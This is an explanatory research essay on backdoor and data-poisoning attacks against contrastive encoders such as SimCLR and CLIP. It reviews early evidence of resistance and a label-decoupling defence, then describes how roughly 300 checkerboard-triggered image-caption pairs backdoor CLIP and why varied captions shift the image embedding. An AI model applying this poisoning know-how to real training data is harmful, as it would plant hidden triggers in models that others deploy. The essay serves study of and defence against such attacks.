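# Why augmentation-invariant contrastive training is easy to backdoor

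## What contrastive training optimises and what a backdoor is

Contrastive learning methods train a neural network by comparing items. The network learns to represent two items that belong together, such as two altered copies of one photograph or a photograph and its caption, in nearly the same way. Most methods also push apart the representations of items that do not belong together. Nobody has to label the images by hand, so developers can train on the vast number of unlabelled or loosely captioned images on the internet. They then reuse the trained network for tasks such as image classification and object detection.

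A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a trained model give an answer the attacker chose in advance whenever a certain mark appears in the input. Without the mark, the model behaves normally. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the idea with a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they carried a special sticker. In that attack, the attacker trained the network and handed it over. An attacker can also succeed with much less access, by slipping a few marked images into a dataset that someone else trains on. Contrastive models are vulnerable to this too. In 2021, a few hundred image-caption pairs were enough to backdoor a model that learns from captions.

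### One photograph, two crops

Before training on a photograph of a cat on a sofa, the program makes two randomly altered copies. It might crop one to the cat's head and front paws and the other to the tail and much of the sofa. It then resizes both crops to a standard size, shifts their colours, and may mirror or blur them. Each random change is an augmentation, and each altered copy is a view of the photograph. Two views of the same photograph form a positive pair, and views of two different photographs, such as the cat and a lorry, form a negative pair.

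An encoder is the network that turns a view into a list of numbers, called the view's embedding. ResNet-50, a common encoder, produces 2,048 numbers. Most contrastive methods scale every embedding to length one before comparing them, so that only direction counts. You can picture each scaled embedding as an arrow from the centre of a sphere to its surface. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

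Training adjusts the encoder until the embeddings of the two cat crops point in almost the same direction. The embeddings therefore have to depend on what the crops share, and not on what differs between them, such as position, scale and tint. This makes the encoder augmentation-invariant, meaning that cropping or recolouring an image barely changes its embedding.

The crops may share something other than the cat, though. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) noticed that crops of one picture tend to have similar colours, and suspected that a network could match them by colour statistics alone and learn little else. They therefore distorted the colours at random. On ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, raising the distortion from an eighth of its default strength to full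 strength increased accuracy from 59.6 to 63.2 per cent. The same change made an ordinary supervised network slightly worse (77.0 to 75.7 per cent). Colour had been a shortcut, because both views contained it and the training objective rewarded matching by colour as much as matching by fur and ears.

### The InfoNCE loss, worked once

The objective takes the form of a loss, a number that training makes as small as it can. The most common one is InfoNCE, which got its name from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. It is still in wide use, as *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) notes. InfoNCE works like a line-up: given one view, how confidently does the encoder pick out its partner from a row of candidates? He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, use a compact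 form, which in slightly different symbols reads:

$$\text{loss}(u) = -\log \frac{e^{\,u\cdot v_0/\tau}}{e^{\,u\cdot v_0/\tau} + e^{\,u\cdot v_1/\tau} + \dots + e^{\,u\cdot v_K/\tau}}$$

Here $u$ is the embedding of one view, the query, and $v_0$ is the embedding of its partner. The embeddings of the $K$ negatives are $v_1,\dots,v_K$, and the denominator sums over the partner and all the negatives. The dot is the dot product, which equals cosine similarity for vectors of length one. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that sets how much a difference in similarity counts, and the logarithm is the natural logarithm.

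Now take a batch of four photographs: the cat, a dog, a teapot and a lorry. The query is the first cat crop, and the line-up holds one view of each photograph, including the second cat crop. With invented similarities and $\tau = 0.5$, the sum goes like this:

| Candidate | Similarity to the query | Divided by 0.5 | Exponential | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second cat crop | 0.9 | 1.8 | 6.05 | 0.64 |
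| Dog | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.82 | 0.19 |
| Teapot | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Lorry | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

The exponentials add up to 9.42, so the partner's share is 0.64 and the loss is $-\log 0.64$, or about 0.44. If all four candidates were equally similar to the query, the loss would be $\log 4$, or about 1.39. The full loss is the average of this quantity over all the views used as queries.

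The loss of 0.44 can fall in two ways. One is to raise the numerator. If the two cat crops come to coincide, so that their similarity rises from 0.9 to 1, the loss falls to 0.38. The other is to shrink the denominator. If the dog moves away until its similarity is 0, the loss falls to 0.35 without any change in the cat pair. Training does both at once, and the shares in the table determine the strength of each pull and push. According to the gradient that Chen and colleagues derive, the pull towards the partner has weight 0.36 (one minus 0.64), and the pushes away from the dog, teapot and lorry have weights 0.19, 0.11 and 0.06. The dog gets the hardest push because it is the easiest to confuse with the cat. Lowering the temperature increases the dog's share of the total push, from a little over half at 0.5 to about 99 per cent at 0.07, the value He and colleagues use.

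Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, gave the two effects names and a theorem. Writing $f(x)$ for the embedding of $x$, they measure alignment by the average distance between the members of a positive pair, and uniformity by how evenly embeddings spread over the sphere:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{positive pairs}}\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|^{\alpha}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{random pairs}}\, e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2}$$

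The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, $\alpha$ and $t$ are positive constants, and lower values are better in both cases. Wang and Isola proved that as the number of negatives grows without limit, InfoNCE (less a constant that depends only on that number) approaches a sum of two terms. One is smallest exactly when the two embeddings in every positive pair coincide. The other is smallest when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, provided some encoder can achieve that. Training on a finite dataset has to compromise between the two, because perfect alignment maps all views of a photograph to a single point, and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere.

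The separation term prevents collapse, where the encoder maps every image to the same point and so achieves perfect alignment. Neither term takes account of class, so photographs of two different cats are a negative pair, just like photographs of a cat and a lorry.

### SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam

Training that matches views of the same image is called instance discrimination, because each image is in effect its own class. Four methods recur in backdoor research, and they differ mainly in how they avoid collapse.

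SimCLR, the method of Chen and colleagues, takes its negatives from the current batch. A batch of $N$ photographs gives $2N$ views, so each positive pair has $2(N-1)$ negatives, or 16,382 at the largest batch size they tried. They compute the loss on the output of a small extra network, the projection head, which they discard after training.

MoCo, from He and colleagues, draws its negatives from a queue of embeddings from recent batches, so the number of negatives does not depend on the batch size. A second encoder produces these embeddings. Its weights are a moving average of the main encoder's weights and keep 99.9 per cent of their old value at each step. This slow change keeps older and newer embeddings comparable.

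*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, which uses no negative pairs. An "online" network takes one view and predicts the embedding that a "target" network gives to the other view. The target network is again a slowly trailing copy of the online network. Constant output would satisfy the loss perfectly, yet Grill and colleagues never observed training drift towards this solution. They hypothesise that the added prediction layer and the slow copy together prevent it.

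SimSiam has no negative pairs either, and it drops the trailing copy. One encoder processes both views, and a small predictor is applied to the output for one of them. The program treats the other output as a constant when it computes the weight changes, an operation called stop-gradient. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, found that removing stop-gradient reduced the ImageNet accuracy of a classifier on the learned embeddings from 67.7 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which is chance.

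All four methods pull two views of the same image together, but only SimCLR and MoCo also explicitly push different images apart. This makes BYOL and SimSiam useful for testing whether a backdoor depends on the pull or the push.

### Captions in place of crops

CLIP applies the same loss to a different kind of pair. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained two encoders side by side, one for images and one for text, whose outputs live in the same embedding space. A positive pair is an image and its caption. Any image with any other caption from the batch is a negative pair. For a batch of $N$ pairs the program fills a grid of $N \times N$ similarities, of which $N$ belong to true pairs and $N^2-N$ to false ones. The loss runs over this grid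 in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(x_j,t_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(x_j,t_k)/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(x_j,t_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(x_k,t_j)/\tau)}\right]$$

Here $x_j$ and $t_j$ are the embeddings of the $j$-th image and its caption, and sim is cosine similarity. The left fraction measures how similar the image is to its own caption relative to all captions in the batch. The right fraction measures how similar the caption is to its own image relative to all images in the batch. The four photographs above and their captions give a grid of sixteen cells. The cat's row is calculated as in the table, with four captions in place of the four candidate views.

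Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs, with a learned temperature and a random square crop as the only augmentation. CLIP never compares two views of the same image, so it can only bring two cat photographs together in its embedding space through their captions. This lets an attacker influence the alignment by writing captions, which is not possible with SimCLR because it does not train on text.

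### How people use the encoder afterwards

An encoder does not classify inputs itself, so someone has to build a classifier on top of it, usually with the encoder's weights fixed, or "frozen".

One way is a linear probe. The developer runs a labelled dataset through the frozen encoder and trains a single linear layer on the embeddings. The layer has one list of weights per class. It takes the dot product of each list with an image's embedding and returns the class with the highest score. Researchers use the probe to measure the encoder's quality, since such a simple classifier can only succeed if the encoder has already separated the classes well. Chen and colleagues reached 76.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching a ResNet-50 trained with labels from the start.

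Different cats end up as neighbours even though the loss pushes them apart, probably because the encoder has limited capacity and reuses features. The features that match two views of one cat also respond to other cats. Wang and Isola add that when the members of a class cluster tightly on a sphere, they occupy a cap, which a hyperplane can always separate from the rest of the sphere.

The other way is zero-shot classification, which needs a text encoder but no labelled images. The developer writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a cat.", and passes it through CLIP's text encoder. Each image is assigned the class whose sentence embedding is closest to the image's embedding. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet by using this wording rather than the class name alone. Their best model reached 76.2 per cent there without using any ImageNet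 training images. They also point out that a zero-shot classifier is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. On most datasets, zero-shot classification scored 10 to 25 points below a linear classifier trained on all the labelled examples.

The probe and the zero-shot classifier both receive only the embedding. If the embedding of a lorry photograph lies among those of cats, both will classify the photograph as a cat, however little it looks like one.

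### The vocabulary of poisoning

The US standards institute NIST (2025) broadly defines poisoning as an attack on the training stage of a model. Here the attacker poisons the data by adding or altering training samples, and the victim trains as usual.

With targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen image. For example, the model might label one photograph of a lorry "cat" but still classify all other lorries correctly. With a backdoor, the attacker wants the model to assign a chosen class, called the target class, to any image that carries the trigger, whatever else is in it. A trigger may be a small patch, like the 16-by-16-pixel checkerboard that Carlini and Terzis (2021) put on 224-by-224-pixel images in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, which covers less than one per cent of the area. It may also be a faint periodic signal spread over the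 whole image. A backdoor is more flexible than targeted poisoning because the attacker need not know in advance which images they will want the model to misclassify.

Poisoned samples can be dirty-label or clean-label. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to arbitrary images and falsely labels them as the target class, so that a lorry with a checkerboard is labelled "cat". This is effective but easy to spot. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) hid 100 such images among 50,000, ranked the whole set with a classifier trained on 1,024 clean examples, and found about 20 of the 100 among the 300 most suspicious images. In clean-label poisoning, the labels stay correct. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes an attacker who adds the trigger only to images of the target class and hopes that the model will associate the trigger with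 that class.

In supervised training, simple backdoor attacks that leave the labels correct mostly fail. When Turner and colleagues added the trigger only to correctly labelled images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for just one class, even at 25 per cent poisoning. A cat with the trigger added still looks like a cat, so the model can predict the label from the cat and gains little from using the trigger. They got around this by first distorting the poisoned images so that the cat was hard to recognise.

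The same distinction applies to captions. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack on CLIP as clean-label if the attacker adds the trigger to images whose captions already mention the target and leaves the captions unchanged.

The size of an attack can be given as a poison count, the number of poisoned samples, or as a poisoning rate, their share of the whole training set. Some authors divide by the number of clean samples instead, which makes little difference at rates of one per cent or below. Three hundred poisoned images in a dataset of 3 million are a rate of 0.01 per cent, but the same rate in CLIP's dataset of 400 million would take 40,000 images. A larger dataset therefore offers protection only if the attacker needs a certain rate rather than a certain count.

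The attack success rate of a backdoor is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues define it as

$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

where $f$ is here the complete classifier, $T$ adds the trigger to the image $x$, and $y$ is the true class of $x$. The condition on the right leaves out images that belong to the target class already. Without it, a flawless classifier with no backdoor at all would score 10 per cent on a test set with ten equal classes. For targeted poisoning there is only one image to test, so Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and counted how many got their chosen image wrong. Researchers report accuracy on clean images alongside, because a backdoor that spoils the model's ordinary work will not stay hidden for long.

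### Nothing to mislabel

In a dirty-label attack on a supervised model, the false label teaches the model to associate the mark with a class. A caption can do the same in an attack on CLIP. SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam train on images alone, so the attacker can use neither. The attacker also has no control over the later classifier, a probe that somebody else trains on clean data for a purpose the attacker may not know. Carlini and Terzis observe that even with captions, the attacker can only try to control where an image lands in embedding space and then hope that the classifier mislabels it. Without captions, the attacker has to control that position using only images.

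Attackers use a method similar to clean-label poisoning. As *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) explains, they put the trigger on images of the target class, and they release these images without labels. Judging by the loss alone, this should achieve very little. If the target class is cats, InfoNCE pulls a crop of a marked cat, meaning one with the trigger, only towards another crop of the same marked cat. It pushes marked cats away from each other and from clean cats. The training data contain no marked lorries, but for the backdoor to work, the encoder must still place a marked lorry among the cats.

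## 2019 to 2022: why learning without labels looked resistant to poisoning

For a few years, much of the published evidence suggested that an attacker who could neither mislabel the images nor tamper with the later classifier could do little harm. There were three reasons for optimism. Contrastive learning is a form of self-supervised learning, which takes its training target from the images themselves and so has no labels to falsify. Contrastive methods also augment every image heavily, which should damage a small trigger. And self-supervision had already made networks more robust to other kinds of bad data.

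### Wrong labels and rotated images

In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier on a second task alongside predicting labels. The training program rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to predict the angle. This task needs no human labeling, because the program knows the angle it used.

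They then spoiled the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and of its hundred-class sibling CIFAR-100. With $K$ classes and a corruption strength $s$ between 0 and 1, an image of class $i$ receives the label $j$ with probability

$$\Pr(\text{label } j \mid \text{class } i) = (1-s)\,[i=j] + \frac{s}{K}$$

where the square bracket is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same class and 0 otherwise. In other words, a share $s$ of the labels is random. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks at eleven strengths from 0 to 1 and averaged their errors on correctly labelled test images. The networks with the extra task first spent 100 passes through the data on rotations alone, then 40 on rotations and labels together.

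Rotation prediction reduced the average error from 27.4 to 21.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 52.6 to 47.4 per cent on CIFAR-100. These averages include strength 1, where the labels carry no information. On CIFAR-100 it also beat a method designed to correct for wrong labels, which averaged 48.3 per cent despite having a trusted 5 per cent of the data to learn from. When every label was correct, however, rotation prediction raised the CIFAR-100 error by 2.3 points. It also raised average accuracy from 72.3 to 76.9 per cent on test images distorted by noise, blur, fog and similar damage.

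This is good evidence that features learned without labels do not inherit label errors, but weaker evidence about poisoning. Random errors spread mislabelled lorries across all the other classes, whereas a backdoor attacker gives images with a particular mark the same false label. Hendrycks and colleagues also did not alter the training images, which are all that an attacker on SimCLR can change.

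In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) remarked that self-supervised methods seem inherently resistant to poisoning that depends on mislabelling, since they use no human labels. They then tried what they call "delusive" attacks, in which the attacker makes faint changes to correctly labelled training images to ruin the model's accuracy on clean ones. The crudest version adds the same random pattern to every image in a class, with a different pattern for each class. Although no pixel changed by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels, this reduced the accuracy of a supervised ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 94.6 to 10.1 per cent, about chance, because the network had learned the patterns and very little about the objects.

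Tao and colleagues ran five attacks of this type against rotation prediction, where the angle replaces the class label. A pattern correlated with the angle lets the network solve the task without using the picture. The attacks "largely hijacked" the training, in their words, and a classifier that they trained on clean data performed poorly with the resulting embeddings.

The test has limits. An attacker would presumably have to add the angle-dependent pattern after the image is rotated, which takes more access than publishing photographs does. The attack also aimed to degrade the model, whereas a backdoor has to leave ordinary accuracy intact. But the result does refute the simplest form of the argument that learning without labels resists poisoning, because training without human labels still has a target, and a pattern in the images may predict it. Tao and colleagues recommended testing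 other self-supervised methods, including contrastive ones, for the same weakness.

### A defence that sets the labels aside

The strongest case for resistance came a year later in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which turned the idea into a defence against poisoned labelled data. They first looked at where poisoned images end up in embedding space. They planted two backdoors in CIFAR-10, one in the style of BadNets and one using the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues. For each, they trained one ResNet-18 with the labels and another with SimCLR, without them. They plotted the embeddings with t-SNE, which maps long vectors to two dimensions and tries to keep neighbours together.

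In the supervised networks, the poisoned images formed a cluster apart from the clean images. Huang and colleagues reported that in the SimCLR networks, the poisoned images lay close to clean images of their true class. A marked lorry with the false label "cat", for example, was still among the lorries. They attributed the network's association of the trigger with the target label to supervised training of the whole network at once. They also argued that SimCLR's strong augmentations damage the trigger so badly that the encoder cannot learn it.

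Their defence therefore delays the labels, in three stages:

1. Remove all labels and train the encoder with SimCLR on the whole dataset, poison included.
2. Freeze the encoder, restore the labels, and train only the classifier layers on top. Then rank the training images by loss and trust the half with the lowest. A marked lorry labelled "cat" should have a high loss, because its embedding belongs with the lorries.
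3. Keep the labels of the trusted half, discard the others, and fine-tune the whole network on both halves with a semi-supervised method, which learns from labelled and unlabelled images together.

Huang and colleagues tested four attacks, all with class number 3 as the target, which in CIFAR-10 happens to be the cats. The BadNets trigger was a 2-by-2-pixel square. "Blended" laid a Hello Kitty picture over the whole image at a tenth of full strength, and WaNet warped the image slightly. These three are dirty-label attacks, and each poisoned 5 per cent of the training set, or 2,500 images. The label-consistent attack poisoned 1,250 images, a quarter of the cat class, and left their labels correct. The figures are percentages:

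| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, frozen encoder plus classifier | Attack success, full defence | Clean accuracy, before and after full defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 94.9, 92.4 |
| Blended | 98.3 | 12.2 | 1.7 | 94.1, 92.2 |
| WaNet | 98.6 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 94.3, 91.2 |
| Label-consistent | 99.2 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 94.8, 91.5 |

On a 30-class subset of ImageNet, the full defence cut the success rates of the three dirty-label attacks from 90–96 per cent to below 0.4 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy. It still worked on CIFAR-10 when a fifth of the training set was poisoned. When MoCo v2 or BYOL replaced SimCLR, no attack succeeded more than 1.3 per cent of the time.

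The middle column is the most relevant to whether contrastive training itself resists backdoors. It shows what the encoder contributes without the full defence's filtering and retraining, which would help against mislabelled images anyway. When Huang and colleagues used a supervised encoder in the first stage and kept everything else, every attack succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time, so the defence depended on the encoder being self-supervised.

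Part of the remaining 5 to 12 per cent may be ordinary classification error. The classifiers on frozen encoders got about 18 per cent of clean images wrong. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, 2 per cent of images from the other classes would be labelled "cat" without any trigger. The Blended attack had the highest remaining rate, and its trigger covers the whole image, so cropping can't remove it. That fits the argument about augmentation, though a loss function designed for noisy labels reduced its rate to 6.2 per cent, close to the others.

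### What the dirty-label attacks lose with their labels

For dirty-label attacks this result is convincing, and the reason has little to do with any special strength of contrastive learning. The BadNets attacker marks images picked at random from the whole dataset. Take the labels away, and about 250 of the 2,500 marked images show cats, about 250 show lorries, about 250 show ships, and so on. The trigger is then no better a sign of cats than of anything else:

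$$\Pr(\text{cat} \mid \text{trigger}) \approx \tfrac{1}{10} \approx \Pr(\text{lorry} \mid \text{trigger})$$

An attacker who instead wanted every marked image classified as "ship" would have released the same kind of pictures with different labels. Only the labels identify the target class, so once the defence removes them, no encoder can learn which class it was, however it is trained.

The results also show that the encoder largely ignored these triggers when they were spread over all ten classes. The second-stage classifier trains on the restored labels, including 2,500 marked images labelled "cat". If the trigger had been prominent in the encoder's embeddings, the classifier could have learned it from those images and rebuilt the backdoor, but it mostly did not.

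An attacker who knows that the victim will train on unlabeled images would instead mark only images of the target class, so that $\Pr(\text{cat} \mid \text{trigger})$ is 1 even without labels. We cannot tell from the dirty-label results whether the encoder would ignore such a trigger.

Huang and colleagues also tested a stronger attack against their own defence. The attacker could alter the whole image, using a pattern optimised to bring marked images close together and push their centre away from the centres of all the classes. The attack succeeded 99.7 per cent of the time without the defence and 1.0 per cent with it. But it aimed to give the marked images a cluster of their own, whereas a backdoor in an unlabelled dataset needs to move them close to the target class, such as cats. Huang and colleagues also optimised the pattern on one trained encoder, and suspected that it lost its effect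 when the defender trained a new one from scratch.

### Marked cats that are hard to recognise

The label-consistent attack comes much closer to a fair test. It poisons only images from the target class, cats, so the trigger appears only on cats even when the labels are removed. The defence still cut the attack's success rate to 0.3 per cent, and the frozen encoder and classifier alone cut it to 5.9 per cent. With only 300 poisoned images and somewhat weaker distortion, the success rate fell from 92.2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. On the face of it, this is evidence that contrastive training resists even a trigger confined to one class.

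Huang and colleagues offer a different explanation in an appendix. The label-consistent attack here distorts each image with an adversarial perturbation, a faint change computed to make a network misclassify it. A person still sees a cat, but to a network the images resemble a mixture of other classes. The trigger therefore appears alongside features of dogs, frogs and lorries, much as it does in a dirty-label attack.

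If that is right, the attack's main refinement, distorting the cat images, weakened it in this test. The distortion hides the cat, which helps against supervised training, but an attack on an encoder needs the trigger to appear together with recognisable cat features. Training SimCLR again with the same trigger on undistorted cats would test this explanation, but Huang and colleagues do not report doing so.

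The results they do report only partly support their explanation. In the main text, they describe a map of embeddings with the poisoned images close to their true class, cats, but in the appendix they describe the same images on the same map as scattered over different areas. Their loss rankings suggest something in between. Among the images labelled "cat", poisoned ones made up 43 per cent of the smallest high-loss selection they examined, compared with 25 per cent of the class as a whole. For BadNets, the corresponding share of the selection was 100 per cent. So the distorted cats were only slightly harder for the classifier than ordinary cats, and many of them probably still had embeddings among those of ordinary cats.

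The trigger's small size could explain some of the rest. A 2-by-2 square covers four of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, so SimCLR's random crops will often miss it, and blur or colour changes can alter it when the crops include it. Huang and colleagues found the defence equally effective for triggers from one pixel to a 4-by-4 square, but they varied the size only for BadNets, where the encoder had no link between the trigger and cats to learn. The label-consistent result could therefore have at least two causes that would not protect an encoder from a larger or more robust trigger on ordinary cats.

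Backdoor attacks on contrastive training already existed when the defence appeared. Huang and colleagues cite two from 2021, the attack of Saha and colleagues on image-only training and that of Carlini and Terzis on CLIP. They exclude both as out of scope, writing that such attacks need control of other parts of training, such as the loss, as well as the data. This is wrong for these two attacks, which only add poisoned samples to the training set, the same access that Huang and colleagues allow their own attacker. As a result, they did not test the defence against the attacks most likely to break it. Other researchers later did, using backdoors made for contrastive training.

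### Distorting the whole training set

Other experiments asked how contrastive encoders cope when the training images themselves are damaged, and several of them favoured supervised learning. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) reports the most direct comparison. The researchers applied one fixed distortion to every image in a dataset, trained on the result, and measured how much accuracy they lost relative to training on intact images:

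$$\Delta = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{original}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{original}}}$$

Some distortions changed the brightness of the pixels. Others cut each image into a grid and rearranged the pieces, or kept the pieces in place and scrambled the pixels inside them, always in the same order for every image. On CIFAR-10, supervised learning lost 16.7 per cent of its accuracy on average. Four self-supervised methods lost more: MoCo v2 lost 20.3 per cent, BYOL 21.1, Barlow Twins 21.7 and DINO 25.2. The gap was wider on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where MoCo v2 lost 28.0 per cent over eight distortions and supervised learning lost about 11 per cent, based on an average of the individual results (the figure in the paper's text is 6.65).

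Contrastive learning held up better than supervised learning, however, when the images looked natural but their source or mix changed. Training on computer-generated copies of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by 7.7 per cent for supervised learning and only 0.9 per cent for MoCo v2. Contrastive encoders trained on clean images also coped better with distorted images later. With ResNet-50 networks, they lost 33 to 37 per cent of their accuracy, while supervised ones lost 40 to 41 per cent. But because the same methods can tolerate damaged training images worse than supervised learning does, their robustness to damaged test images is weak evidence that they resist poisoning.

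The researchers traced much of the weakness to augmentation. Random crops of an ordinary photograph still look like photographs, but two crops of a shuffled one contain different jumbles. Cropping before shuffling closed most of the gap. With images cut into an eight-by-eight grid, MoCo's accuracy was 59.5 per cent when shuffling came first and 73.5 per cent when cropping came first, against 82.6 per cent on intact images. A poisoner's changes always come before the crop, the order that lowered accuracy more, because the victim applies the augmentations during training. However, these were not backdoor experiments, since every image had the same distortion and it could not single out a class.

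A later theoretical paper explains why more data may not make up for such damage. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, studied simple linear encoders trained to match two views, on data with some useful directions and some that contain only noise. Such an encoder has room for a limited number of directions. It keeps those that vary most from image to image relative to how much augmentation disturbs them. With unlimited data, it discards the noise only if every noise direction $i$ satisfies

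$$\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \theta_i + \alpha^2\gamma_i} < \delta$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the variance of the noise in the data and $\theta_i$ is the variance that ordinary augmentation adds in that direction. The number $\alpha$ measures how strongly the augmentation also imitates the noise, and $\delta$ is the lowest ratio of the same kind among the useful directions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the images have variance 4 along a useful direction and augmentation adds 1, so $\delta$ is 0.8. Along a noise direction, the images also have variance 4, but augmentation adds only 0.1. The ratio there is 0.98, so the encoder keeps the noise direction over the useful one. If the augmentation imitates the noise at full strength ($\alpha = 1$), the ratio falls to 0.49 and the encoder drops the noise direction. This condition does not depend on the number of training images. But a supervised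 linear model with enough data learns to ignore the noise at any $\alpha$, because it is trained on many images with the same label and different noise.

Van Assel and colleagues found a similar pattern in deep networks. Fog over CIFAR-10 images degraded the embeddings of VICReg, a view-matching method, much more than those of a supervised network. Adding mild artificial fog to the augmentations then improved the separation between classes. On ImageNet images with random noise, the accuracy of a linear probe on BYOL fell from 67.2 per cent at the mildest noise level to 56.4 per cent at the most severe. Methods that reconstruct missing parts of an image did worse still, with MAE falling from 61.6 to 44.8 per cent. All these experiments corrupted every class alike, so the noise could crowd out useful features but could not become associated with a particular class.

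## 2021: a few hundred image-caption pairs backdoor CLIP

Fog over every image can make an encoder worse, but unlike a caption, it can't train the encoder to place marked lorries among the cats. Whoever puts an image on the web can usually write the text next to it, and developers collect such pairs for CLIP-style training without checking them by hand. Carlini and Terzis were the first to measure how many false pairs an attacker would need. They say the attack required no new technical ideas. They added poisoned pairs to a dataset and trained an open-source version of CLIP on it with the usual settings.

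### Three pairs for one image, 300 for a backdoor

Most of the experiments used Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3 million captioned images from the web. The image encoder was a ResNet-50, and the text encoder was a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each model trained for 30 passes through the data in batches of 1,024 pairs, which took about 100 GPU-hours. The later classifier sorted images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

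Carlini and Terzis began with targeted poisoning. They chose a photograph and a class at random, such as a picture of a lorry and the class "basketball", then paired copies of the photograph with different captions about basketball. They took the captions either from the training set, by searching for the class name, or from the 80 sentence templates that CLIP's developers wrote for zero-shot classification. Most captions found by searching fitted the class, though a few did not, such as "basketball hoop with no net on side of rural home". Three poisoned pairs among 3 million were enough to make the zero-shot classifier give the attacker's answer 40 per cent of the time across 32 models, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing.

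For the backdoor, they put the checkerboard in the upper left corner of many different images and gave each one a caption about the target class. This time they used only captions from the training set, so the attacker did not need to know the templates. With 300 such pairs, or 0.01 per cent of the data, the zero-shot classifier assigned about half of all triggered test images to the target class. Each backdoor needs its own model, so testing three poison counts with 32 models each took nearly 10,000 GPU-hours. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy on clean images.

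Carlini and Terzis compare these rates with about 1 per cent for earlier attacks on supervised learning and 0.1 per cent for targeted poisoning of semi-supervised learning. The comparison, which makes CLIP look a hundred to a thousand times more fragile, mixes two kinds of attack. The supervised attacks were clean-label, which are harder, while their own is dirty-label because the captions are false. In a 2025 study of poisoned CLIP data, Huang and colleagues put the usual rate for supervised backdoors at 1 to 10 per cent when the attack doesn't have to be clean-label.

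Percentages also exaggerate the gap, since 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 is only 500 images. CLIP needed a few hundred poisoned images, somewhat fewer than a small supervised classifier, even though its dataset was sixty times as large. Strikingly, 300 poisoned pairs worked about as well among 3 million pairs as among 50,000.

### Which of the two encoders gives way

When a supervised network is trained on a photograph of a lorry labelled "cat", the label is fixed, so the network can reduce its loss only by changing how it processes the photograph. In CLIP, the attacker writes a caption instead of a label, and the model also learns how to embed that caption. If the lorry is paired with a caption about basketball, training can reduce the loss by moving the photograph's embedding towards basketball, the caption's embedding towards lorries, or both. The attacker wants the photograph's embedding to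 move. If only the caption's embedding moves, the photograph's embedding stays near those of other lorries, and the only result is one caption with an odd embedding.

Carlini and Terzis tip the balance by varying the captions. Suppose a single image with embedding $u$ appears with $m$ captions whose embeddings are $t_1,\dots,t_m$. Training tries to raise all $m$ similarities, and their sum is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} u\cdot t_i = m\,(u\cdot\bar t)$$

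where $\bar t$ is the average of the caption embeddings. The image encoder can raise the whole sum by moving one embedding, whereas the text encoder would have to move $m$ of them. Captions taken from the training set also belong to genuine basketball photographs already, so moving them away would increase the loss on those pairs.

The formula also suggests why the image ends up with the concept as a whole and not with one particular sentence. Among vectors of length one, the best $u$ points in the direction of $\bar t$, and averaging cancels what is peculiar to each caption. Say, with invented numbers, that each caption's embedding is 0.6 times a shared "basketball" direction plus 0.8 times a direction of its own, at right angles to all the others. The similarity between the best $u$ and the shared direction is then

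$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64/m}}$$

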